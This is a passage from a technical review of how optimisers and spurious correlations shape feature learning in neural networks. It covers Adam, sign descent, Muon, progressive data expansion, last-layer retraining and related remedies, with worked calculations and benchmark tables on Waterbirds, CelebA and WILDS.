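Tang and colleagues add a second reason, based on weight decay. Between two appearances of an image, the gradient from its noise gradually fades from Adam's averages. If the gap is long enough, weight decay dominates the update and erases the noise the filter had memorised. The feature isn't erased this way because it has no such long gaps between appearances.

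For Adam, their theorem requires the number of batches per epoch to exceed a logarithmic threshold. For AdamW, the number must also be much larger than the square root of n. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, this means batches well below about 220 images, ignoring constants. Many ordinary training runs meet this condition, so the result of Zou and colleagues does not describe Adam as people commonly use it. The result remains relevant to small datasets and very large batches.

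Tang and colleagues also trained two standard networks, VGG16 and ResNet18, on CIFAR-10 with batches of 16 to 8,192 images. Test error rose sharply beyond a certain batch size for both Adam and AdamW. A ResNet-50 trained on 100 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes also did worse with larger batches. These trends fit the theory, but a simpler possible cause is that the large-batch networks did not train for long enough. In 100 epochs of CIFAR-10, batches of 16 give more than 300,000 steps and batches of 8,192 only about 700. Test error alone does not show whether the cause is short training, memorised noise or a reversed feature. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that some modern image networks do well with large batches, contrary to their prediction, and suggest that architecture and normalisation may explain this.

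### Sign descent and Muon

Small batches may not protect every optimiser that uses signs. Signum averages the gradients before taking the sign, so a noise entry keeps moving at full speed after its image has left the batch, until a gradient of the opposite sign or weight decay stops it. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* reports a similar difference for linear classifiers, where Signum approaches the same kind of solution at every batch size, but the solution that Adam approaches with small batches depends on the data. That result does not cover the patch-wise network, so it does not show whether Signum would learn a feature with the wrong sign there.

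Steps of equal size can also help. Vasudeva and colleagues study Gaussian clusters in which two directions carry information about the class and the best boundary is bent. They prove that gradient descent learns only one direction and draws a straight boundary, while sign descent learns both. Their analysis assumes unlimited training data, so there is no individual noise to memorise, and neither direction is a trace of the wrong class. Adam also did better than SGD on six benchmark datasets with spurious correlations, including Waterbirds. Equal steps speed up the learning of anything with a small gradient, whether that is a useful second feature or the noise of a single image.

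*On the Optimization and Generalization of Two-layer Transformers with Sign Gradient Descent* (2024) compares optimisers on a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, using data made of signal and noise. Sign descent and Adam converged much faster than gradient descent, but gradient descent again generalised better, with a small gap between training and test performance.

Muon, a newer optimiser, treats a layer's weights as a matrix and adjusts each update so that all the independent directions in the update have the same strength. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, trained networks on handwritten digits with an added pixel whose position revealed the label. SGD learned the digits better when the pixel was faint, and Muon did better when it was bright. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable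 Features than Adam*, found that networks trained on ImageNet with Muon performed better on corrupted images than those trained with Adam or SGD. They also prove that Muon reaches larger margins in a one-layer model. Neither study includes feature noise that opposes the core feature.

For the data of Zou and colleagues, a simple bound suggests that Muon should be less prone to the reversal than Adam. One Muon step can change a filter's response to a patch by at most η times the patch's length. In the simulation this is about η for the noise patch, compared with 8η for sign descent, so having many noise entries does not speed up noise fitting under Muon as it does under sign descent. But Muon also removes much of the difference in gradient size that protects the feature under gradient descent. The bound does not determine how fast the response to v itself would grow, so it cannot rule out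 a reversal.

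## Spurious patches: cues that co-occur with the label

Ordinary gradient descent still learns the core features when feature noise is the only obstacle. But a spurious patch can mislead it, because the patch contains a cue, such as the grass in car pictures, that agrees with the label in most training images.

Feature noise is weak, so the activation function suppresses it, whereas a spurious patch may be stronger than the core patch. In most models, feature noise also points to a wrong class, so relying on it would raise the training loss. Relying on a spurious patch lowers the loss on every image where the cue agrees with the label.

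### Why only the difference between classes counts

Shen and colleagues give a short calculation for this case. Suppose grass appears in a share r₁ of the car pictures and a share r₂ of the cat pictures, and the grass direction is at right angles to every core feature. Each car picture with grass pushes a filter towards the grass direction, and each cat picture with grass pushes it away. With equally many cars and cats, the filter's inner product U with the grass direction follows

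U′ = ¼ (r₁ − r₂) U^(q−1).

This is the same growth law as for a core feature that appears in a share (r₁ − r₂)/2 of all images. If grass appears in 90% of car pictures and 20% of cat pictures, the grass feature grows as fast as a core feature that appears in 35% of all images. The grass feature does not grow if grass appears in 90% of both car and cat pictures.

The published equation has an extra factor of 1/n, and the published learning time has an extra factor of n. Both appear to be mistakes, since r₁ and r₂ are already shares of the images, and the paper's next paragraph gives the size of the same term without 1/n. The factor changes the conclusion, because with it the network could learn the cue before memorising its training images only if r₁ − r₂ exceeded σ^q, which is impossible when the noise is longer than a feature.

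Without it, the cue has the same kind of cutoff as a core feature. In the earlier example with 10,000 images and noise of length 5, the network learns the cue first if grass appears in at least about 125 more pictures of one class than of the other. A cue that appears in half of all images, independently of the label, would reach that difference by chance about once in 80 cases. If photographs contain many possible cues, the network could learn a few that correlate with the label only by chance.

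Shen and colleagues present this as intuition and say they did not prove it. The calculation describes only the start of training, when every loss factor is one half, and leaves out competition with the core feature. Every image contains a core feature, and once the network has learned either the core or the spurious feature well enough to fit an image, that image contributes little to learning the other.

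### Core and spurious patches in the same image

Deng and colleagues analyse this competition. Each image has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and a second sign a, which equals y with probability p, the agreement rate. The image consists of

- one core patch, β_c y v_c;
- one spurious patch, β_s a v_s;
- random noise in all other patches (the proof uses just one).

The vectors v_c and v_s are perpendicular and have length 1, so β_c and β_s are the strengths of the two features. The patches may appear in any order. The cue is always present and only its sign varies, much as every Waterbirds picture has either a water or a land background.

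The network is the patch-wise network with the activation z³. Let A_c and A_s be a filter's inner products with v_c and v_s. The filter's response to the core patch is β_c y A_c, so the slope 3z² contributes a factor of β_c². The update also adds a multiple of the patch itself, which contributes a third β_c. The sign of the core patch always cancels the sign of the label, but the sign of the spurious patch does so only when a = y. With all loss factors at one half, this gives

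A_c′ = (3/2) β_c³ A_c²

A_s′ = (3/2) β_s³ (2p − 1) A_s².

The factor 2p − 1 is the share of images in which the cue agrees with the label, p, minus the share in which it disagrees, 1 − p.

The loss factors change during training, so Theorem 2.2 gives a range for each growth rate. Apart from the step size, constants and logarithmic factors, A_s grows at a rate between β_s³(2p − 1)A_s² and β_s³pA_s². The rate for A_c is between β_c³pA_c² and β_c³A_c². The spurious feature grows faster even in the least favourable case if

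β_c³ < β_s³ (2p − 1).

If instead β_c is larger than β_s, the ranges favour the core feature at any agreement rate. Between these two cases the ranges overlap, so they don't determine which feature wins, although the two equations above suggest that it would usually be the core feature. The table shows how strong a cue must be to meet the condition.

| Agreement rate p | 2p − 1 | How much stronger than the core feature the cue must be |
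|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | No strength is enough |
| 55% | 0.1 | 115% |
| 75% | 0.5 | 26% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 7.7% |
| 95% (Waterbirds) | 0.9 | 3.6% |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.7% |

When the condition holds by a wide enough margin, the theorem shows that after a number of steps of order 1/(ηβ_s³σ₀), at least one filter's response to the spurious patch is of order 1, while every filter's inner product with v_c is still about as small as at the start. Here η is the step size and σ₀ is the size of the initial weights.

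The 3.6% for Waterbirds should not be taken literally, because the theorem hides constants and logarithmic factors that could easily outweigh such a small margin. Its proof also assumes that β_c³ shrinks towards zero as the number of entries in a patch grows, while β_s³(2p − 1) does not, so it covers only cues that are far stronger than the core feature. For random noise, the proof follows earlier work in assuming that the filters' responses stay near their starting size, which rules out memorisation in advance.

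Random starting weights blur the boundary further. At p = 0.95, a cue that is 10% stronger than the core feature grows about 20% faster from an equal start. But with 40 filters, a rough calculation suggests that the best filter for the core feature starts at least 20% ahead in more than a quarter of training runs, and the network would then learn the core feature first. If the cue were exactly 3.6% stronger, the network would be equally likely to learn either one first.

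### Average accuracy p, worst-group accuracy zero

For a new image, the network sums yβ_c³A_c³, aβ_s³A_s³ and the cubed noise response over all filters. At the time the theorem describes, the spurious term is of order 1 and the other two are tiny, so the predicted class is a. Like the background-only classifier for Waterbirds, the network is then right exactly when the cue agrees with the label. Its average accuracy is therefore p, and its worst-group accuracy is zero.

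Deng and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with 10,000 training images, 50 entries per patch, p = 0.98, β_c = 0.2 and β_s = 1. By the equations above, the factor in the spurious feature's growth rate is 120 times the one in the core feature's. If both inner products start at 0.01, the core feature's rises only to about 0.0101 by the time the network has learned the spurious feature. The trained network classified 97.7% of all test images correctly, but none of those in the worst group. When they swapped the two strengths and kept p at 0.98, the network learned the core feature, so a high agreement rate alone does not produce the failure.

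In practice, networks rarely have a worst-group accuracy of zero. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), ordinary training gave worst-group accuracies between 20% and 84% on Waterbirds and CelebA. The analysis excludes 33 of 200 runs because they fell below a minimum worst-group accuracy, so the true range may extend lower. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair. Gender is the spurious feature because few of the blond people in the training set are men.

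One reason for the difference is that the theorem covers only the early part of training. At that point, images with a misleading cue still have large loss factors, so they continue to push the filters towards the core feature, and the network may learn it later. Another reason is that Deng and colleagues, like many others, start their practical networks from weights trained on other photographs. Such a network can detect many parts of a bird before it sees Waterbirds, whereas the theorem starts from small random weights.

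Networks can also learn the spurious feature first without a cubic activation. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a similar order of learning for networks that behave like linear functions of their weights, again when the spurious feature is frequent and stronger than the core feature.

### Starting with balanced groups

If the cue agrees with the label in exactly half of the images, 2p − 1 is zero and the pushes along v_s cancel. Deng and colleagues state in Lemma 3.1 that the gradient along the spurious feature is zero from the beginning of training. The cancellation is only approximate, because the loss factors differ slightly between images. But if the network starts to respond to the cue, the images where the cue agrees with the label get smaller loss factors than the others, so the net push tends to reduce the response.

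Their training method, progressive data expansion (PDE), uses this in two stages:

1. In the warm-up, the network trains on a balanced subset with equally many images from each combination of label and cue. For Waterbirds, whose smallest group has 56 images, this subset has 4 × 56 = 224 of the 4,795 training images.
2. In the expansion, the method repeatedly adds a few randomly chosen images (ten at a time for Waterbirds) and trains for a while after each addition.

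The final network is the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on separate validation images. PDE requires the cue to be annotated in every training image so that it can form balanced groups.

Deng and colleagues attribute the success of the second stage to momentum. With momentum, each step follows a running average of past gradients, so the gradients from the warm-up continue to push the filters towards the core feature after the unbalanced images arrive. This effect must be brief, because with the averaging coefficient of 0.9 from their simulation, a past gradient loses 99% of its weight after 44 steps.

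The patch model suggests a more lasting protection. A network that has learned the core feature already classifies most new images correctly, so their loss factors are small and they hardly push it towards the cue. In the simulation, momentum mattered less than the gradual expansion:

| Training after the warm-up | Worst-group accuracy, momentum kept | Worst-group accuracy, momentum reset |
|---|---|---|
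| Add images gradually | 93.0% | 92.5% |
| Add all images at once | 74.2% | 67.7% |

On Waterbirds, however, accuracy fell quickly when Deng and colleagues reset the optimiser after the warm-up, so momentum may matter more in large networks.

### Benchmark results

Deng and colleagues compared PDE with GroupDRO on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. In CivilComments, the network has to recognise toxic online comments, and mentions of demographic groups are the cue. GroupDRO, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced together with Waterbirds, gives more weight to whichever group currently has the highest loss. The first four columns of figures show worst-group accuracy.

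| Dataset | Ordinary training | Balanced subset only | GroupDRO | PDE | Average accuracy, ordinary training | Average accuracy, PDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.0% | 86.9% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 97.1% | 92.4% |
| CelebA | 45.0% | 86.1% | 86.3% | 91.0% | 94.8% | 92.0% |
| CivilComments | 58.2% | 64.7% | 69.4% | 71.5% | 92.2% | 86.3% |

PDE raised worst-group accuracy on every dataset and lowered average accuracy by three to six percentage points. The drop in average accuracy is expected, because a cue that agrees with the label in most test images helps a network on average. On the two image datasets, most of the improvement comes from balancing the training data. Training on only 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images raised worst-group accuracy by almost 17 points, which supports the claim that imbalance causes the failure.

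It is less clear how much the expansion contributes. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 86.0% to 90.3% with the expansion, but the published settings imply that the best network had seen only about 50 images beyond the first 224. On CelebA, the same calculation implies that the best network occurred during the first expansion, after 50 new portraits had been added to the first 5,548. The method also lowers the learning rate (the step size) after the warm-up, by a factor of 100 on Waterbirds. When Deng and colleagues left the rate unchanged on that dataset, worst-group accuracy was only 85.4%. Some of the gain may therefore come from smaller steps and longer training. A fair test would continue training on the balanced subset alone at the same lower rate.

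PDE also trains quickly. Its best Waterbirds network took the equivalent of 9 passes through the full training set, compared with 92 for GroupDRO. At PDE's higher learning rate, GroupDRO took about 15 passes but reached only 77.3% accuracy on the worst group. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also found GroupDRO slow, often requiring several hundred passes and sometimes more than a thousand.

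PDE's lead in accuracy is less secure. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* lists GroupDRO results of 90.6% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA, both higher than Deng and colleagues obtained. By those figures, PDE is slightly behind on Waterbirds and 1.7 points ahead on CelebA. Deng and colleagues also report 92.9% on Waterbirds for a method that retrains only the last layer of a network, although that method also trains on the validation images.

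The 2025 paper also changed the smallest group between training and testing. In one test on CelebA, none of the blond men in the training set wore glasses, and all of those in the test set did. PDE's worst-group accuracy fell from 91.0% to 56.3%, and GroupDRO's from 89.3% to 59.8%. On Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were waterfowl in training and seabirds in testing, and PDE's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 84.4%. Balancing the groups removes the advantage of the cue that defines them, but it cannot add variation that the smallest group lacks.

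Three benchmarks are also a narrow basis for ranking methods. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that the best methods on one benchmark often do poorly on another.

### Regression without patches

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, reach related conclusions without patches or a race between features. Their input has a core part and a spurious part, such as a boat and its blue background. The label depends only on the core part and random error, but the two parts are correlated. They train a linear model to predict the label by minimising the squared error plus a ridge penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights.

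To measure reliance on the cue, they keep the background, replace the boat with an unrelated object, and compute the covariance between the model's output and the original label. The covariance is zero if the model ignores the background.

Without a penalty (λ = 0), and with more training examples than weights, the covariance is zero on average. Least squares then recovers the true weights, which are zero on the spurious part, apart from random errors. A positive λ changes this, because the model can reduce its total squared weight by splitting the prediction between two correlated inputs.

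A case with only two inputs shows the effect. The core feature and the cue are each +1 or −1, and they agree with probability p = 0.95, so their correlation is 2p − 1 = 0.9. With unlimited data, the weights are as follows.

| Penalty λ | Weight on the core feature | Weight on the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

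As λ increases, the weight on the cue first rises and then falls, as Bombari and Mondelli find in general. At large λ both weights shrink, but the cue's share of the total continues to rise, so the fall does not make the classifier safer.

The connection with Deng and colleagues becomes clear when the inputs have different strengths. Under a strong penalty, each weight is roughly proportional to its input's covariance with the label, which is β_c for the core feature and β_s(2p − 1) for the cue. Multiplying by the strengths again gives the contributions to the output. The model then misclassifies every image in which the cue disagrees with the label if

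β_c² < β_s² (2p − 1).

This condition is the same as the patch-wise network's, but with squares in place of cubes. At p = 0.95, it requires a cue 5.4% stronger than the core feature. The two conditions are similar because stopping gradient descent early affects a linear model much as a ridge penalty does, and Theorem 2.2 describes a network early in training.

Bombari and Mondelli also define a simple cue as one whose variation lies mostly along a few directions. A blue background is simple because its pixels vary together. They measure simplicity with the largest eigenvalue of the cue's covariance matrix, which is the variance along the cue's most variable direction, and their upper bound on the model's reliance on the cue grows with this value. In an experiment with 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of boats and trucks, they spread the background's variation more evenly over its directions, and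 the model relied on the background less. The patch model assumes the simplest possible cue, with all its variation along v_s, and β_s² corresponds to the eigenvalue.

Choosing λ by ordinary test performance does not remove the model's reliance on the cue. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, with enough data and uncorrelated core inputs of equal variance, the λ with the lowest test loss lies in a range where this reliance is positive and still increases with λ. The cue helps to predict labels as long as the correlation between cue and label is the same in the test images as in the training images.

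To study over-parameterised models, which have more adjustable weights than training examples, they analyse a two-layer network whose first layer stays random and whose second layer learns. If the network is wide enough, its predictions match those of the linear model with a different penalty. This effective penalty is positive even when λ = 0, and it grows with the nonlinearity of the activation. In an example with 800 inputs and 2,000 training examples, the effective penalty is about 0.05 for the tanh activation, a smooth S-shaped curve, and the network relies on the cue. For a nearly linear activation, the penalty is about 0.005 and the reliance almost disappears.

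A fully trained two-layer ReLU network also relied on the cue at λ close to zero, on both the coloured digits and the boats and trucks. The theorem does not cover this network, because its first layer is trained. In the patch-wise network, reliance on a cue prevents the network from forming a core feature. This cannot happen in the model with a random first layer, because training only reweights fixed features.

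## Whether the core feature is suppressed or learned but unused

A network that labels pictures by their grass may never have learned to recognise a car, or it may have learned what cars look like and still give the grass more weight. It makes the same mistakes in both cases. If it has already learned what cars look like, it needs only a new final layer that reweighs its existing features. Otherwise, it has to learn a new feature.

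### How a cue suppresses XOR

The best case for suppression is a theorem by LaBonte and Muthukumar. Their inputs are lists of d entries, each +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two entries, so it is +1 if they differ and −1 if they are equal. Neither entry alone predicts the label. The third entry is the cue, which equals the label with probability p, and the rest are random.

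The network has two trained layers of weights and uses ordinary ReLUs. The input isn't divided into patches, so every neuron receives the whole list. Each training step uses fresh examples, which rules out memorisation. Four neurons would be enough to compute XOR, one for each combination of the first two entries.

The cue has an advantage from the start. Inputs of class +1 begin with either (+1, −1) or (−1, +1). In a neuron that adds to this class's score, the two kinds of input push each of the first two weights in opposite directions. These pushes cancel unless the neuron is active more often on one kind than on the other. At first, the random entries mostly determine when the neuron is active, so the pushes almost cancel. The pushes from the cue don't cancel in this way, because it has the same sign in most inputs of the class.

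Training then has three phases, where η is the step size:

1. Within about √(log d / d)/η steps, the neurons that add to class +1 all respond positively to the cue, and those that add to class −1 respond negatively.
2. Over the next log log d/η steps or so, the cue weights grow exponentially. The XOR weights grow too, but their initial push is smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end of this phase, the network's answer equals the cue on almost every input.
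3. For the rest of training, the cue holds back XOR. Inputs in which the cue is right have large margins and contribute little. The cue also largely determines when each neuron is active, so the opposing pushes cancel even more completely than before.

Theorem 3.2 states that after about log(d)/η steps, accuracy is close to 1 on inputs where the cue agrees with the label and close to 0 on the others. The same kind of network would learn XOR in about that many steps without the cue.

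The theorem therefore shows that the network has not succeeded by a certain point in training, but not whether it succeeds later. It also requires the share of inputs with a misleading cue, 1 − p, to be far below 1/log d, where d is the number of entries in an input. This bound is 0.22 for 100 entries and 0.07 for a million, so the share must shrink to zero as inputs get longer. Only the third phase requires this condition.

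The proof's other conditions are far from those used in practice. With 100 entries and starting weights of size 0.01, the proof requires more than nine billion examples per step. But LaBonte and Muthukumar saw the same three phases in simulations with 5,000 examples per step and p = 0.9.

### Learned but outvoted

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, argue that ordinary training learns both the core feature and the cue. In their model, one patch contains both features, and a second contains weak random noise. The training images come from two "environments", such as two hospitals or two cameras. The core feature agrees with the label equally often in both environments, but the cue agrees more often in one than in the other. In their main example, the core feature agrees with the label in 75% of images,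 and the cue agrees in 90% of images in one environment and 80% in the other.

Their Theorem 4.1 covers cues that are more reliable, on average, than the core feature. Both features grow throughout training, and the cue grows more at every step. The proof uses the activation σ(z) = z, so the network is in effect a linear classifier. For the main example, it is easy to work out where such a classifier ends up. The best score adds up the log-odds of the two features, log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 and log(0.85/0.15) = 1.73:

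F = 1.10 × (sign of the core feature) + 1.73 × (sign of the cue).

Whenever the cue and the core feature disagree, the network follows the cue, so it gives exactly the same answers as one that had learned only the cue, even though its weight on the core feature is far from zero. On images where the cue is unrelated to the label, it is correct half of the time. Setting the cue's weight to zero would raise this to 75%, with no change to the core feature's weight.

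This argument assumes that the core feature is as simple as the cue, since each is a single direction. XOR has no such direction, so LaBonte and Muthukumar can reach the opposite conclusion without contradicting the argument. For nonlinear activations, Chen and colleagues argue only that a network behaves like a linear model early in training.

### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this possibility in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. Their method, deep feature reweighting, trains a network as usual, freezes everything except the last layer, and uses logistic regression to fit a new last layer on a small set of images in which the cue and the label are unrelated. If accuracy on the difficult groups recovers, the frozen layers must already have contained the core feature in a usable form. This method reached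 92.9% on Waterbirds in the comparison by Deng and colleagues.

Chen and colleagues applied it to WILDS, a collection of benchmarks in which the test data come from different places, times or groups than the training data. The last column uses features from their training method, FeAT, described below.

| Dataset and task | Measure | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained | FeAT, last layer retrained |
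|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, tumours in tissue slides | Average accuracy | 74.3% | 95.1% | 95.3% |
| CivilComments, toxic comments | Worst-group accuracy | 55.5% | 77.3% | 77.3% |
| FMoW, land use from satellites | Worst-region accuracy | 33.6% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| iWildCam, animals in camera traps | Macro F1 score | 28.2 | 23.2 | 23.5 |
| Amazon, ratings of reviews | Accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer | 51.1% | 48.0% | 49.3% |

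CivilComments fits the "learned but unused" account well. The gain on Camelyon17 is harder to interpret, because the retraining there used part of the test data. On iWildCam and Amazon, retraining made the results worse, so a badly weighted last layer does not seem to be the main problem.

Even the success on Waterbirds is weaker evidence about training than it seems. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, took a network pretrained on ImageNet and fitted a new last layer both before and after training it on Waterbirds. After training, the new layer reached 95.0% accuracy in the worse of two groups, those with water and those with land backgrounds, only 1.8 percentage points better than before. The network could already tell the birds apart before training on Waterbirds, and training mostly left that ability intact. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, note that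 a network trained on Waterbirds from random starting weights does not learn to tell the birds apart at all.

### When the last layer has too little to work with

Ye and colleagues also show when retraining fails. Their condition compares how unreliable the two features are. (They call this unreliability "feature noise", but it has nothing to do with traces of other classes.)

In their model, a two-layer linear network predicts a number y. This number equals a core part plus a random error with variance V_c, and the cue equals y plus a random error with variance V_s. During training, the best prediction gives the core feature a weight of

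V_s / (V_c + V_s)

and gives the cue the rest. In the test data, the cue contains only its own random error.

Suppose the first layer has combined the core part and the useless cue into a single feature with these weights. If V_s is four times V_c, the weights are 0.8 on the core part and 0.2 on the cue. A new last layer can multiply the feature by 1.25, which restores the core weight to 1 and leaves a weight of 0.25 on the cue. The mean squared error is then 1.25 times the best possible. If V_c is instead four times V_s, the core weight is 0.2 and the cue weight is 0.8. Restoring the core weight to 1 then takes a factor of 5, which raises the cue weight to 4 and the error to five times the best possible. A smaller factor would reduce the error but leave the core weight below 1.

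For larger networks, the theorems bound the error after retraining. If the core feature is more reliable than the cue, this error eventually falls to at most 1 + V_c/V_s times the best possible. If the cue is more reliable, the error has a lower bound, which can be as high as 1 + V_c/(2V_s) times the best possible.

To test this on Waterbirds, Ye and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels in the training and retraining images, but none in the test images. The background still disagreed with the label in 5% of training images. The table shows accuracy in the worse of the two background groups, always with a retrained last layer.

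| Flipped labels | Ordinary training | Freeze then Train | ImageNet features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 94.5% | 93.2% |
| 4% | 92.8% | 92.9% | 92.6% |
| 6% | 90.8% | 92.8% | 93.0% |
| 10% | 87.6% | 92.4% | 93.1% |

At 6% and above, where the labels match the background better than they match the birds, ordinary training leaves the network with worse features than it started with. The same happened on Dominoes, where each image has a photograph above a handwritten digit, which is the cue. Training improved the retrained accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points when the photograph was the more reliable feature, and reduced it by up to 12 points when the digit was. On CelebA, training still helped, but the benefit shrank from 2.5 points to 0.5.

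Ye and colleagues propose a remedy called Freeze then Train. It selects the main directions of variation in the pretrained features without using the labels, freezes them, and trains the remaining features as usual. In the table, a quarter of the features are frozen. This prevents most of the damage, but when 10% of the labels are flipped, using only the ImageNet features works slightly better. The method is therefore mainly a safeguard for networks whose pretraining already covers the core feature.

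### Delay instead of suppression

Qiu and colleagues connect the two accounts by calculating how fast a network learns the core feature once it has learned the cue. Suppose the network relies on the cue as well as it can and has learned nothing else. Its score is then log(p/(1 − p)) in the direction of the cue, or 2.94 at p = 0.95. An image whose cue is right has a loss factor of 1 − p, and an image whose cue is wrong has a loss factor of p. Both kinds of image push the network towards the core feature, with an average strength of

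p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

If the cue were unrelated to the label, every loss factor would be one half. The cue therefore multiplies the core feature's growth rate by 4p(1 − p), which is 0.19 at p = 0.95, so learning continues but takes about five times as long.

This explains why a network can appear to have suppressed a feature that it would eventually learn. In the simulation by Deng and colleagues, where p was 0.98, the core feature's weakness alone made it 120 times slower to learn than the cue. The factor 4p(1 − p), about 0.08, slows it further, so it would need roughly 1,500 times as long as the cue.

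LaBonte and Muthukumar reach a similar conclusion for XOR when p stays fixed as d grows. In that case, the cue weights stop growing when the margin reaches log(p/(1 − p)), the same value as above, and XOR can catch up. They prove this only for an idealised single neuron, for which they derive when XOR overtakes the cue. The table gives this time for an XOR weight that starts at 0.001. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, counted from when the cue has settled.

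| Agreement rate p | Growth of the core feature relative to no cue | Time until XOR overtakes the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.75 | 17 |
| 90% | 0.36 | 18 |
| 95% | 0.19 | 27 |
| 99% | 0.04 | 84 |
| 99.9% | 0.004 | 571 |

The times rise more slowly than the middle column suggests, because a neuron that has learned a reliable cue also has a larger output weight, which speeds up its learning of XOR. This speed-up may not occur in a full network, since XOR appeared in the simulations in neurons that had not specialised in the cue. When the correlation was weak enough, several of the ten neurons learned XOR at around step 500, or time 25, and the network then classified both groups correctly.

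Qiu and colleagues ran similar experiments on a 100-neuron network using parities, which are longer versions of XOR. The label was the product of ten entries, and the cue was the product of four others. The time needed to learn the core feature hardly changed until p reached about 0.8, then rose steeply. Even at p = 0.99, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly. A cue nearly as complex as the core feature still caused a considerable delay.

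### How a delay becomes permanent

These results assume an unlimited supply of fresh examples. With a fixed training set, the network may memorise the images with a misleading cue before it learns the core feature. The growth laws for the two-patch images give a rough estimate of when this happens. Once the network has learned the cue, the core feature grows with strength 2p(1 − p). A misleading image has a loss factor of p, so the network memorises its noise at a rate proportional to p/n. For a core feature of length 1 and noise of length σ, the core feature wins if

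n(1 − p) > σ^q / 2.

The left side is the number of images with a misleading cue. With the earlier values of σ = 5 and q = 3, the network needs at least 63 such images, however many other images it has. With fewer, it memorises them, and the remaining images do little to train it on anything beyond the cue.

The experiments of Qiu and colleagues support the same conclusion. On fixed sets of 20,000 or 40,000 examples, a reliable cue both delayed and lowered the final accuracy, and many runs ended with a poorly learned core feature. They also show that once a neuron has specialised in the cue, training can stop moving it towards the core feature, so a network with too few neurons might never learn that feature.

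Both accounts apply to the same network in a harder version of Dominoes. The core feature was a cat or a dog, and the cue was a truck or a car, with p = 0.95. The network's accuracy on balanced test images was about 85% when trained without the correlation and 69% when trained with it. Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised the latter to 78%. A little over half of the loss therefore came from underusing what the network had learned of the core feature, and the rest from learning that feature badly or not at all.

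### Separate groups of neurons

Retraining the last layer works best if different neurons carry the two features, because the new layer can then switch one group off. In the parity experiments, Qiu and colleagues saw this separation in the individual weights. Early in training, the weights of some neurons concentrated on the cue entries and stayed there, while those of others slowly shifted to the core entries. Before retraining, the last-layer weights of the core neurons were on average 1.6 times as large as those of the cue neurons. Retraining on balanced data raised this ratio to 57, while retraining on data with the original correlation, with a penalty on large weights, raised it only to 3.6.

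The evidence from real photographs is much weaker. On Waterbirds, a last layer fitted to the birds relied on 135 neurons, one fitted to the backgrounds relied on 72, and 6 neurons were in both groups. Qiu and colleagues take this as a sign of separate subnetworks, but two random selections of these sizes from the 2,048 neurons in the second-to-last layer of the ResNet-50 they tested would share about 5. On CelebA the overlap was 12, compared with about 10 expected by chance. The two features therefore depend on largely different neurons, which is enough for retraining to work, but these counts do not show that training actively keeps them apart.

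The network also retains the cue after learning the core feature. Qiu and colleagues explain this by calculating the best response to the cue for a given confidence in the core feature. As that confidence grows without limit, their loss function gives a best response of ½ log(p/(1 − p)), half the original value, rather than the zero they state. At p = 0.95, the response falls from 2.94 towards 1.47. The remaining response does no harm while the response to the core feature is much larger, but it could matter for a new image in which the core feature is faint.

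### What each account recommends

If the network has learned the core feature, retraining the last layer is the remedy that takes the least computation, although it requires some images in which the cue is unrelated to the label. If the cue has kept the network from learning the core feature, the training has to change. Balancing the groups lowers p, so the network learns the cue more slowly and the core feature faster.

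Another option is to train more on the images whose cue is misleading. Just Train Twice (JTT) finds these images without annotations. It trains a first network briefly, assumes that the images it misclassifies are the ones with a misleading cue, and gives them more weight in a second round. This requires a period in training when the network has learned the cue but not yet the core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that such a period exists for XOR, and their first two phases give a minimum length for the first round. When the cue is almost as hard to learn as the core feature, however, the network learns both together. On the harder version of Dominoes, Qiu and colleagues found that the first network's errors overlapped poorly with the images whose cue was misleading, and the second round gave a worst-group accuracy of only 53%.

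Chen and colleagues examine a third remedy, which penalises features whose relation to the label varies between environments. Their example, IRMv1, adds a penalty when scaling the network's output up or down would reduce the loss in one of the environments. They prove that applying a strong penalty from the start of training prevents the network from learning either feature, since an output of zero incurs no penalty. Once the network has learned both features well through ordinary training, the next step with the penalty strengthens the core feature and weakens the cue. But if the core feature is still close to its starting value, the same step weakens it further. Such penalties can therefore help a network select among features it has already learned, but rarely make it learn new ones.

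FeAT is their method for supplying those features first. After each round of training, it separates the images the network classifies correctly from those it gets wrong. The next round concentrates on the misclassified images, while an extra loss term preserves what the network learned from the others. They tested it on coloured handwritten digits whose colour agrees with the label more often than the shape does. On test images with the colour correlation reversed, ordinary training reached an accuracy of 12.4%. IRMv1 reached 59.8% with features from ordinary training and 70.6% with features from FeAT, close to the 72.0% of a reference network. Ordinary training had therefore learned the shapes, but not well enough. In the WILDS table, by contrast, FeAT improves the retrained results by at most 1.6 percentage points.

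### Features that are uncorrelated with the label

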